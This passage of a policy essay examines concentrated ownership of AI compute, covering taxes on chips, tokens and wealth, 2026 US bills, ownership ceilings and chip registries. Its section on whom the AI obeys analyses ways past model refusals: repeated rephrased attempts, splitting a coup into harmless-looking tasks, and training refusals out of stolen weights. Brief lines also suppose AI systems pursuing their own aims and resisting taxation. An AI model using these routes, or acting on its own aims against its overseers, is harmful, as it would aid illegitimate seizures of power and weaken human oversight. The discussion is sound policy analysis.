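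Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. They doubt that many other countries could do the same. A reader of the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, their example of failure, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions were the reason.

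Other studies of democracies have had conflicting results, partly because few democracies outside the rich world have much oil. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy*, which Drago and Laine rely on, describes oil's effect on democracies as ambiguous. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement on oil's political effects than a decade earlier.

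Guyana should be a good place to look for early signs of the resource curse. ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015, and oil already provides more than 37% of government revenue. After losing the 2020 election, the ruling party refused for five months to accept the result. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) attributes this to ethnic polarization, a winner-take-all electoral system, and parties with little commitment to democracy, rather than to oil. Guyana had all three problems before it had oil. But commercial production began only in 2019, so it is too early to rule out later effects.

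Oil states treat their people very differently. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, infant mortality was still 109. These figures, which Drago and Laine quote, show that *Position* (2026) is wrong about Oman when it claims that most citizens of oil states like it live in abject poverty. *Position* advocates a token tax and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI policing would remove the threat, and that rulers could then take the benefits back.

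The evidence on established democracies is reassuring, but it doesn't cover the situation that worries Drago and Laine, because every democracy in these studies still depended on its citizens. Norwegians, for example, still do Norway's work and serve in its army, and about 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil.

### People who already live without work

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that the leverage argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labor has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. Trammell and Ho explain how this could continue even if the recipients had no power. Everyone, including the rich, keeps paying taxes because courts funded by other people's taxes would punish anyone who stopped.

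The elderly are a weak example because they vote in large numbers and most workers expect to grow old. Support for people severely disabled from birth is better evidence, because they have never worked and are too few to decide most elections. But the voters who support them still have leverage.

Growth would shrink the share of national income needed to support people generously. If national income rose tenfold and the population stayed the same, the government could pay everyone today's average income with 10% of the total.

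Trammell and Ho think no one should rely on this arrangement lasting. By the same logic, robot owners could make yearly gifts to everyone else and punish any owner who didn't, but nobody proposes relying on that. A shock, or a new bargain among the rich, could end either arrangement. This is one reason to consider schemes that give people some control over capital as well as an income. Existing benefits are good evidence that people can keep an income without valuable labor, but weaker evidence that they could keep a say in how large it is.

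### Seizing a data center

Data centers are large and use a lot of electricity, so their owners can't hide them or move them quickly. Governments have taken control of such assets before. Andersen and Ross describe how almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized foreign oil companies' property. Carvalho adds that governments took over factories during major wars, and that Henry Ford's plants switched from cars to bombers in the Second World War. A functioning state could send the police if an owner of compute openly defied it.

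The state would find it harder to run what it had seized. The police might find the chips but not the model's weights, or they might find the weights but nobody willing to operate the system. If the state couldn't buy new chips, its share of the world's compute would also shrink quickly, as any owner's would, while the company built its next data centers in another country.

The state's advantage also depends on having police and judges who can work without the developer's AI. The state could easily raid a developer whose AI wrote advertisements, but one whose AI dispatched police cars and scheduled court hearings might be able to stop the raid by switching it off.

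Even if the government seizes the compute, the power only moves from the owners to the government. Drago and Laine strongly oppose centralizing AI in a national project, because a government that controlled the AI would also control production. In Carvalho's worst case, the largest AI companies become partners of the security services. If that happened, the government and the owners might stop limiting each other's power.

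### Rival owners

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI chips. It would have good reason to oppose a government controlled by Microsoft, and it could afford to pay lawyers and fund opposing politicians. Drago and Laine expect several competing AI powers, partly because slow progress in robotics would keep the first one from getting too far ahead. The reader who criticized the comparison with Norway also doubted this, objecting that the book seems to assume a handful of owners would stay at about the same level.

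Competition among compute owners makes it harder for one of them to dominate everyone else, but it gives people less protection from the owners as a group. All the owners would gain from lower taxes on compute and could lobby for them together. Competition wouldn't make human labor valuable again either. Two companies competing to sell the cheapest AI labor would need people no more than a single company would, and neither could easily afford to be generous while the other spent all its money on chips.

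### Whom the AI obeys

In the discussion so far, the AI does whatever its operator orders, but a developer can train a model to refuse. Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models using a constitution it published in January 2026. In it, the company observes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people. It wants Claude to refuse to cooperate, as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things that Claude must never do. In less extreme cases, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether people are gaining power by fair means, remain accountable to courts and elections, and are acting openly.

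A model like this weakens the link between owning chips and commanding labor. The president in the earlier example could buy a million chips, and the AI still wouldn't help cancel the election. Such a model also departs from the narrow sense of alignment, because it puts some of society's interests above its operator's orders.

AI refusals differ from human ones, however. Copies of one model will probably all refuse or all comply, whereas human officials each decide separately. A plotter can also secretly ask a model for the same thing a thousand times in different words, which a president can't do with a general. If the model complied just once in a thousand attempts, and each attempt were independent, a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A coup would be harder than this suggests because it would take many acts of compliance, but a plotter could break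 it into tasks that looked harmless.

Anthropic could also change the training. In the same constitution, it asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, including by resisting retraining, because a model might have bad values without knowing it and people need to be able to correct it. Claude may refuse to join a coup, but Anthropic doesn't want it to sabotage the training of a successor that would join one. The protection therefore lasts only while the people in charge of training want to keep it, or while someone else can make them keep it.

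A government might order the company to remove the refusals. Anthropic's constitution also doesn't cover every specialized model the company makes. Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads published ones may be able to train the refusals away with far less compute than it took to make the model. Refusals therefore constrain customers and chip owners more than they constrain whoever controls the weights and the training.

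### When owning compute matters

Few of these routes require the powerful person to own compute, as the table shows.

| Route to power | Who could use it | Is owning compute necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and media | Anyone with enough money | No |
| Cutting a country off from AI labor | A model developer or a chip owner that rivals can't replace | No, control of the model can be enough |
| Replacing officials and soldiers | Whoever controls the government and has an obedient model | No, a government can rent or seize the chips |
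| Citizens' loss of leverage | Nobody has to act, but rulers and owners benefit | No, it follows from automation whoever owns the chips |

Spreading ownership of compute more widely would do little to stop a president who already had an obedient model and enough chips to replace the civil service. It would do more to reduce the political influence of concentrated wealth, because more people would have money to spend on politics. It could also restore some of the leverage people lose when AI replaces their work, but only if the new owners could withhold their compute as workers can withhold their labor.

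Owning compute matters most to people who expect resistance. A ruler whose AI officials run on rented chips can lose those officials if the cloud company objects and turns off the chips, so anyone planning to govern without public consent would have a strong reason to own or seize the chips first.

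## Taxing compute and its output

Taxes are the mildest remedy for concentrated ownership of compute, because owners keep their compute and lose only part of what it earns. Virginia already taxes the electricity its data centers use, and members of Congress proposed several more taxes on AI in 2026.

Even a government that didn't care who owned the chips would have a reason to tax them. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, as Ramzanali reports in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). Early in 2026 the economists Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of national output:

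R = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labor's share of income and ε measures how much less people work when a tax cuts their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay makes people work about 5% less. Wage taxes could then raise at most 43% of output when labor's share is 55%, 9.5% when it is 10%, and about 1% when it is 1%. US taxes total about 25% of output, which wage taxes alone could not raise once labor's share fell below about 29%.

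Growth would make up for some of this. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth could add as much as $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030 under existing law. It projects a smaller gain if more of the new income goes to capital.

### What a government can tax

Of Ramzanali's 34 taxes, those that affect compute apply at six points between the chip factory and the shareholder. The others, such as taxes on robotaxis, data brokers and layoffs, have little to do with compute.

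| What the tax applies to | Examples from the list | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Equipment tax, tariff or export fee | Data center operators, importers and exporters |
| Data centers and their power | Electricity, property and emissions taxes | Data center operators and owners |
| Revenue | Taxes on data center receipts, cloud computing or AI sales | Operators, cloud providers and AI companies |
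| Tokens | Token tax | AI companies and their business customers |
| Profits above the normal return | Windfall profits tax | AI companies |
| Owners' wealth | Wealth tax, higher capital gains tax | Investors, rich individuals and heirs |

Existing taxes collect little from AI. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they don't make a profit. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make large profits, but Ramzanali quotes effective federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet and between 1.4% and 3.6% for the other three, compared with an official rate of 21%. One reason for the low rates is that companies can deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they start using it.

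### Which taxes stop a data center

Suppose an installation of chips costs $100 and has to earn $35 a year before anyone will build it. Of that, $30 covers depreciation, at the 30% a year that Albrecht thinks plausible for AI hardware, and $5 is the normal return. If it earns $50 a year, the remaining $15 is rent.

A government that takes 80% of the rent collects $12 and leaves the investor $38, so the installation is still worth building. A flat charge of $20 a year would leave only $30, so investors would put their money elsewhere and the government would collect nothing.

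The table adds two less profitable installations and a 3% tax on revenue. Nobody builds an installation that keeps less than $35.

| Earnings before tax | Left after an 80% tax on rent | Left after a flat $20 charge | Left after a 3% tax on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $38.00 | $30.00 | $48.50 |
| $40 | $36.00 | $20.00 | $38.80 |
| $36 | $35.20 | $16.00 | $34.92 |

The revenue tax takes a tenth of the best installation's rent but more than the weakest installation's entire rent. A tax on revenue can therefore stop some investment even at a low rate, while a tax on rent need not stop any, even at a high rate.

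Rent is hard to measure. Korinek and Lockwood describe a way to tax it without estimating the normal return. Companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once but can't deduct interest. At a rate of 21%, buying the $100 installation cuts the company's tax bill by $21, so the company spends $79 of its own money. It then keeps 79% of the earnings, so its percentage return is the same as it would be without the tax. The government has in effect bought 21% of the installation, and it gains only if the installation earns more than the normal return.

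American law already allows the immediate deduction, but it also lets companies deduct interest. Korinek and Lockwood point out that together the two deductions can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner want to end the immediate deduction for data centers. Michel, in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, replies that the deduction is equal treatment and not a handout. Michel is right about the deduction on its own, but a data center built with borrowed money gets more than equal treatment because its owner can also deduct the interest. Ending the interest deduction would correct that more precisely than ending the one for equipment.

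Two problems remain. A company without profits has no tax bill to reduce, so it would need a refund, which governments are reluctant to pay. And since some high profits only compensate for risk, taxing them could discourage future risky investments.

Korinek and Lockwood also suggest considering taxes further up the supply chain. A tax on the economic rent in a chipmaker's margin need not reduce the number of chips. A $5,000 tax on each chip probably would, because some buyers would not pay the higher price.

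### Taxing inputs and taxing final services

Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with $100 of compute or $110 of staff time. A 20% tax on compute raises the cost of using compute to $120, so the insurer uses staff. The government gets no revenue, and the economy has spent $110 on a job that could have been done for $100. If the government taxes the insurance policy instead, the insurer owes the same tax whichever method it uses, so it uses compute, which is cheaper.

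The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general version of this result in 1971. It explains why many economists want to tax consumption but not business inputs. *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (Michel 2026) applies the same reasoning to state sales taxes. An exemption for data center equipment is a subsidy if only data centers get it, but not if it is part of a general exemption for business inputs.

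Korinek and Lockwood build their advice on this distinction and divide the future into two stages. In Stage 1, labor earns a shrinking share of income, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They recommend making consumption taxes the main source of revenue at this stage. By their rough calculation, a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current US taxes.

A consumption tax also reaches existing fortunes without penalizing saving. With a 25% tax, someone who has $1 million can buy $800,000 worth of goods and pay $200,000 in tax. If they first invest the money until it doubles, they can buy $1.6 million worth. The tax takes a fifth of their purchasing power in both cases, so waiting doubles what they can buy, just as it would without the tax.

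On this view, a token tax makes sense for people who use AI for themselves but not for businesses. Someone who pays for an AI tutor would owe the tax, while a drug company using the same model for research would not. Korinek and Lockwood suggest collecting it as part of a value-added tax, which already refunds businesses for the tax on their purchases. They count taxes on compute as taxes on capital and would use them in Stage 1 only as a supplement, if evasion or other problems limit how much consumption taxes can raise.

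A small tax on capital does little harm, because the investments it prevents were barely worth making. Korinek and Lockwood also find that the best rate is higher if the tax office can't separate ordinary capital from something in fixed supply, since part of the tax then falls on economic rent. Compute in 2026 may be a case where the two are hard to separate. In the earlier example of an H100 that rented for $2.74 an hour and cost $1.80 to provide, about a third of the price was economic rent. But that rent also attracts builders, so a heavy tax on it could prolong the shortage.

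The argument against taxing inputs assumes that the insurer's staff have other useful work to do. If they would otherwise be unemployed, the economy loses less by employing them than the example suggests. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showing that a tax on machines that replace labor can be worthwhile when it is costly to compensate workers in other ways. The economist Simon Johnson, whom the Cato Institute (2026) quotes and disagrees with, thinks a tax on compute is worth considering as a way to slow automation.

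Korinek and Stiglitz find that this approach stops working once labor has lost most of its value, so a compute tax meant to slow automation is most useful early on. Korinek and Lockwood think a compute tax is a poor way to raise money during that early period.

### When most output is never consumed

In Stage 2, AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use up a growing share of it, so consumption taxes miss most of that output. This could happen because AI systems pursue their own aims, but it could also happen with aligned AI. Korinek and Lockwood's model also covers the case where a few owners already have everything they want and reinvest almost all their income. A founder who spends every dollar of profit on more data centers would pay very little consumption tax.

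The government then has to tax capital itself, and must decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow, like someone harvesting a forest. In the model, an AI entity owns all the capital, and people live on the tax revenue. The best tax rate is:

τ = 1 − β

Here β is the weight people give to well-being a year from now relative to well-being today. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%.

Suppose the AI entity has 100 units of capital, which grow by 20% a year before tax. After one year, a 4% tax takes 4.8 of the 120 units and leaves 115.2, while a 10% tax takes 12 and leaves 108. The higher tax gives people more for the first 14 years and less after that. By year 30, the 4% tax yields about 335 units a year and the 10% tax about 121. More patient people would choose a lower rate because they care more about later years.

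A 4% tax is heavy when it applies to the whole stock of capital. In this example it takes 24% of the first year's growth.

The exact figure depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Korinek and Lockwood's main result assumes that doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being. They consider it more realistic to assume that extra consumption loses its value faster, which makes the best rate in this example about 11%. If the capital doubled every year, the same formula would give about 31%, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to wait.

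Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that taxing capital in Stage 2 would be such a radical step. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits. Weinzierl argues that if people were still in charge, they would live in such abundance that discouraging some investment would hardly matter. Taxing the owners would also make the political system more legitimate, a benefit that standard models leave out. Weinzierl also asks why AI systems, if they were in charge, would let anyone tax them.

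That last question applies to human owners too. Korinek and Lockwood assume the government can set any tax rate, but an owner rich enough to bring about Stage 2 might be able to prevent the tax. If so, a government would need to establish its power to tax capital before it depended on the revenue.

### The American proposals of 2026

Virginia has charged data centers 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour since July 1, including for electricity they generate themselves. The state can keep up to $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators, according to Techstrong IT, and the tax expires in June 2028. At that rate, the industry reaches the limit at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and using more power doesn't increase the total it pays after refunds.

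A federal bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at any data center with a capacity above 1 megawatt. It would divide the money equally among five funds, for purposes such as housing, highways and cleaning up hazardous waste. Salinas estimates that the charge would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

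Senator Elizabeth Warren also wants to tax the energy that AI data centers use. She proposed this in a May essay for TIME, along with higher taxes on corporations and the rich, according to her office's *Warren for TIME* (2026). Two months earlier, she had reintroduced a bill for a 2% annual tax on fortunes above $50 million, which about 260,000 Americans have, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Elizabeth Warren* (2026).

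Wyden's plan would tax data center operators' receipts. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests a "low single-digit rate", with exemptions for small local operators and companies' own small computer rooms. Equipment in service before 2024 would reduce the tax, except at the largest companies. The staff invited comments until the end of August and planned to publish draft legislation in the fall.

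Representative Greg Casar introduced the token tax bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), in the House on August 6. AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was more (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and they would rise with unemployment. The unemployment measure includes people who have given up looking for work (PolicyRisk's bill summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*). The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

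The table shows what these taxes would add to the cost of running one H100 for an hour. It assumes the chip and its share of the building use 1.1 kilowatts, the chip rents for $2.74 an hour, and the AI company renting it uses it to sell $5 of AI services an hour.

| Tax | Status | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | In force | 1.2 cents |
| Salinas, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Referred to House committees | 1.1 cents |
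| Wyden, if the rate is 1 to 3% of receipts | White paper | 2.7 to 8.2 cents |
| Casar, 3% of AI revenue | Referred to House committees | 15 cents |

All four taxes together would cost at most about 25 cents, roughly a quarter of the 94 cents of rent in the earlier example, so they would probably stop very few data centers while chips were as scarce as in 2026. An electricity tax would have to reach about 85 cents per kilowatt-hour to take all of that rent. If the rental price fell to $1.80, there would be no rent left to tax, and any of the four taxes would make some new chips not worth buying.

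Some in the technology industry want to go further. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay a 10% token tax.

### Cheap tokens

Tokens are awkward to tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, asking how anyone would identify a single token. Casar replies in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. But a developer could halve any per-token tax by changing how its model divides up text so that each token covers twice as many letters.

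Falling prices cause a bigger problem for a fixed charge per token. A charge of 20 cents per million tokens is 2% of the price when they sell for $10, and 20% when they sell for $1. Casar's bill avoids both problems by taxing the value of the tokens, so the revenue depends on total spending. If the price falls by 90% and customers use five times as many tokens, the revenue halves. In 2026 spending was growing quickly, and a 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue of nearly $45 billion a year would have raised about $1.3 billion.

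Taxing the value of tokens may still raise very little compared with the taxes it is supposed to replace. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $60,000 and pays $12,000 in income and payroll taxes. If AI does the same work for $600 of tokens, Casar's tax raises $12 or $18. The other $59,400 goes to the employer as profit or to customers as lower prices. Taxes on profits and consumption reach that money, but a tax on AI services does not. This is a strong reason to think a token tax could only be a small part of the answer. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, whom Leddy quotes, similarly warn that a specific tax on AI would do far less than its supporters hope.

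### Companies that run their own models

If Google runs its own model on its own chips to improve its search engine, it makes no sale, so there is no revenue to tax. The Wyden plan would therefore assume a minimum level of receipts. Officials would add up a year's share of the cost of the equipment and building, plus wages, electricity and a profit margin. With $2.5 billion of annual costs and a 15% margin, a data center would owe tax on at least $2.875 billion, even if it sold nothing. The rule would apply to companies with, for example, more than $25 billion of data center assets, and to data centers that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year.

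Casar's bill has a similar safeguard if its token tax covers internal use. PolicyRisk describes a tax on the tokens a company processes. Under that version, a company that processed $10 billion worth of tokens and sold half would owe $200 million on its tokens but only $150 million on its revenue. But the sponsors' own summary, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to the tokens companies sell, which would leave in-house use untaxed.

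Open-weight models are harder to tax, since a company can download one and run it without buying tokens. Under Casar's bill, the company would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to determine why the company was using AI. They could probably do that after a mass layoff. But employers seem to be adjusting to AI mostly by hiring fewer young people, and a new company might use AI for bookkeeping without ever having employed a bookkeeper.

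Electricity taxes avoid these disputes because a meter records every kilowatt-hour, whoever owns the model and whatever it is doing. But economists least want to tax the inputs that are easiest to measure. Consumers' use of AI and companies' rents would be better to tax but are harder to identify. A low electricity tax may be a reasonable compromise, since it wastes little at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The rates needed to replace taxes on wages would be harder to justify and might drive data centers abroad.

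### Who ends up poorer

A company that is taxed may pass the cost on to others. Trammell and Patel recommend a global progressive tax on capital to prevent extreme inequality, but Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying it.

In the $100 example, investors need $5 a year after depreciation. If the government taxes that income at 20%, they need $6.25 before tax, so a new installation has to earn $36.25 instead of $35. Installations that would have earned $36 no longer get built. Investors in the installations that still get built keep at least $5, but workers have fewer machines, so they produce and earn less. A worldwide tax wouldn't solve this problem, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

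Albrecht adds that the conditions Trammell and Patel describe would make this worse. They expect capital to multiply quickly whenever the return is high enough, so a tax would also shrink it quickly. Firms that can easily replace workers with machines can also easily cut back on machines when a tax makes machines more expensive.

This objection is serious for the years when production still needs both people and machines, but it depends on two conditions that may not hold for compute. One is that the supply of compute responds to the tax. As long as factory capacity limits the number of chips, customers already pay as much as they are willing to for the existing chips, so a tax of 30 cents an hour would reduce the owner's income from $2.74 to $2.44, which still covers the $1.80 it costs to provide the chip.

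The other condition is that workers need the machines to be productive. In Restrepo's final state, where AI can do all bottleneck work, output is the sum of what compute produces and what people produce. If a tax reduced the stock of compute from 40,000 units to 30,000, the economy would shrink by a quarter but wages would stay the same. Paying out the revenue would leave workers better off. So a tax on compute hurts workers most while they still earn a large share of income, and hurts them less as that share falls and they need the revenue more.

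### Slower growth

In today's economy, a tax on capital eventually leaves a country with fewer machines and lower output, but growth then continues at about its old rate. If machines can build more machines without human help, the tax can permanently reduce the growth rate.

In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labor, output grows by about 15.2% a year if capital earns 20% a year and people give next year's well-being 96% of the weight of this year's. A 25% tax on the return to capital lowers growth to 10.4%. After 30 years, the untaxed economy is about 70 times its original size, and the taxed one is about 19 times.

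Someone who cares mainly about total output would find that cost enormous. Weinzierl would presumably reply that people in an economy 19 times richer than ours have little to complain about, provided they receive some of the income. That seems convincing for a country without rivals or for the world as a whole, but it is weaker if a rival country grows at 15% and turns its lead into military power.

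The Tax Foundation opposes special taxes on AI and prefers a shift toward consumption taxes whatever AI does to the economy. This shift would avoid most of the harm to growth, but it would also leave owners free to keep accumulating compute.

### Revenue or less concentration

Ramzanali notes that governments have long used taxes to check concentrations of power as well as to raise money. Most of the taxes discussed here would do much more to raise money than to check power. If every owner of compute pays the same rate, each has less income, but Google still owns a quarter of the world's chips. A uniform tax could even increase concentration if the smallest and least profitable data centers closed first.

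Wyden's exemptions for small operators have a small effect in the opposite direction. Suppose a tax led the hyperscalers to buy 3% fewer chips, and smaller owners bought those chips instead. Once the new chips had replaced the old ones, the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute would be about 69% instead of 71%.

Consumption taxes do even less to limit owners' power. They reduce what an owner can spend on luxuries, but an owner who wants influence can keep buying chips without paying the tax. Korinek and Lockwood's exemption for businesses would also let a company run thousands of AI lobbyists without paying any token tax, because lobbying for a company is a business use.

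A wealth tax comes closer to addressing the problem. A fortune that grows by 8% a year is 47 times its original size after 50 years, but with Warren's 2% tax it would be about 17 times. If the fortune grew by 40% a year, the tax would only reduce its growth to about 37% a year.

Wealth taxes can also weaken a founder's control of a company. The founder in the earlier example has 12% of the shares and 58% of the votes. If the founder pays a 2% tax each year by selling shares, and the shares lose their extra votes when sold, the founder would lose that majority after about 14 years. A founder who can pay the tax from dividends or loans would keep it for longer.

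Relying on a few companies for revenue is also risky. Governments funded by oil have less need to listen to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on five data center owners might be in a similar position. It would have a reason to protect those owners' profits, and the owners could threaten to stop investing. A consumption tax that millions of people pay might preserve more of the link between taxation and accountability, although this benefit would be smaller if those people got their income from the government.

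Taxes can change who owns compute if governments design them for that purpose. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed collecting a tax in company shares. *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, an LPE Project article by the legal scholars behind the idea, argues that this would give the public a voice as well as revenue. Governments could also tax compute at a rate that rises with the owner's share of the world's total. If the rate on everything above a tenth of that total were high enough to remove any profit from holding it, the tax would effectively limit ownership, and the government would have to decide which companies count as a single owner.

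## Limiting how much compute one owner may hold

A rich enough owner can pay a tax and keep every chip, but a ceiling removes that option. The table shows what four possible rules would have required of Google, which owned about 5 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Rule | Example | What Google would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | No owner may hold more than 2 million H100-equivalents | Shed about 3 million |
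| Maximum share | No owner may hold more than 10% of the world's total | Shed about 3 million |
| Rising levy | Owners pay $7,000 a year for each H100-equivalent above 2 million | Pay about $21 billion a year or shed chips |
| Structural separation | No company may both rent out chips and develop AI models | Sell its cloud business or its AI laboratory |

The fixed ceiling and the maximum share start out the same but diverge as the world's compute grows. If the total grew 2.5-fold in a year, the fixed ceiling would fall to 4% of it, while the maximum share would rise to 5 million H100-equivalents, the amount Google already had. Google could then comply with the maximum share by adding nothing to its fleet for a year, provided that other companies bought the 7.5 million H100-equivalents it would have needed to keep its quarter of the total.

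The levy in the table is slightly more than a chip's yearly rent in the earlier example, about $6,600 (94 cents an hour for 7,000 hours of use). An owner who cared only about profit would therefore sell the excess, but one who wanted influence might pay the $21 billion. A levy is weakest against owners who want power more than money.

### What people have proposed

Few people have proposed limiting how much compute one company may own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines what is probably the closest published idea, a "hardware cap" that would restrict the chips anyone may own and use. Its example cap of five H100s is 400,000 times lower than a 10% ceiling would be, because it is meant to slow dangerous AI research.

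*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a rule that would stop any one state from expanding its AI resources faster than its rivals. Applied to companies, this rule would come close to capping each company's share of compute. *LLM Harms* (2025) mentions cap-and-trade for computing operations, which would limit the total but let the richest companies buy up the permits. It also says that antitrust scholars want compute quotas, but the works it cites appear from their titles to be about other subjects.

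Other proposals limit the compute used for a single AI system. *Keep the Future Human* calls for a hard cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an international agreement that would ban training runs above a threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centers, and send new chips only to those centers. Companies could still run existing models, so an owner of 5 million H100-equivalents could comply and run as many AI workers as before.

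### Separating clouds from AI developers

Antitrust writers have mostly tried to limit which businesses an owner may combine. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) gives a detailed plan to bar companies that rent out servers and basic software platforms from also owning AI models or the applications that depend on them. Amazon, for example, would have to sell its cloud business, and the two companies could not share staff or directors afterward. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about two thirds of the cloud market and operate about six in ten of the world's AI data centers.

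Congress separated railroads from coal mines in 1906. A railroad that owns a mine has a reason to carry its own coal first, and a cloud company that owns an AI developer has a similar reason to give that developer scarce chips first. Ramzanali also proposes a weaker remedy that would leave the companies intact but forbid them to favor certain customers when supply is short.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) raises the possibility of barring cloud providers from investing in AI developers, and AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests a similar ban for chip designers. Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* proposes regulating cloud computing as a public utility.

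Separation would stop a cloud company from using its chips to favor its own AI, but it wouldn't reduce the number of chips the company owned. Ramzanali's plan also exempts companies that use only their own chips, which he acknowledges would leave Meta free to build data centers for its own models. A company with enough work for its chips could escape the rule by no longer renting any out, which would further concentrate control of AI labor.

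A split can also leave the same people in charge. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in all the successor companies. If Google gave its shareholders equivalent shares in a separate cloud company, with the same number of votes per share, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would together control both. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid common control as well as shared directors.

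### Counting the chips

Anyone enforcing a ceiling has to know how many chips there are. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why counting them is feasible. People can copy data and algorithms almost for free, but a chip can be in only one place, and whoever has it can keep others from using it. Inspectors can measure its speed and memory. Large clusters are hard to hide, although an owner might put one underground. In 2022, AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so inspectors could ignore phones and laptops.

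Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of chips. Factories would give each chip a unique identifier, and chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Auditors could then look for missing chips. Building a secret factory would be very difficult, since only ASML makes the necessary lithography machines, which cost $150 million to $200 million each according to Vanderbilt University (2023). A known factory might hide some of its output, but inspectors could compare its reports with the materials it bought.

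In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described Nvidia as having over 90% of the market for data center GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers used. But by the end of 2025, Google's own TPUs were equivalent to almost 4 million H100s. A company that designs chips for itself need not sell them. A registry based on sales would therefore miss many of these chips, so it would have to start recording them at the factory.

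The US government also lost a source of information in January 2025, when President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that required companies to report the location and computing power of large clusters. The trade publication Capacity reports that his administration later drafted rules that would make companies anywhere in the world get US approval before buying AI chips, with requirements that depend on the size of the purchase. Those rules might never take effect, but if they did, they would create much of the record needed to enforce a ceiling, although for a different purpose.

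### Finding the owner

A registry might list a chip's owner only as an obscure company. The regulator would have to trace the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls that company, and decide how large a stake counts as ownership. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited holdings of radio frequencies in the 1990s, it generally treated a stake of 20% or more as ownership. If an investor owned 25% of each of three companies, and each company owned 9% of the world's compute, the FCC's rule would count the investor as holding 27%, above a 10% ceiling. If the regulator counted only the investor's portion of each company's compute, the total would be 6.75%, within the ceiling.

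Renting is a larger loophole in a limit on ownership. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little hardware, so the limit wouldn't affect it however much it rented. Google could use the same loophole by selling 3 million H100-equivalents to an investment fund and renting them back for ten years.

The obvious way to cover leased chips is to count a long lease as a holding of both the owner and the tenant. Cloud companies already record what customers use to bill them, and Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring these companies to verify large customers' identities and report heavy use. With leases counted this way, OpenAI would be just under a ceiling of 2 million H100-equivalents. But if the regulator counted only running chips, perhaps 16 million, a 10% ceiling would be 1.6 million and OpenAI would probably exceed it.

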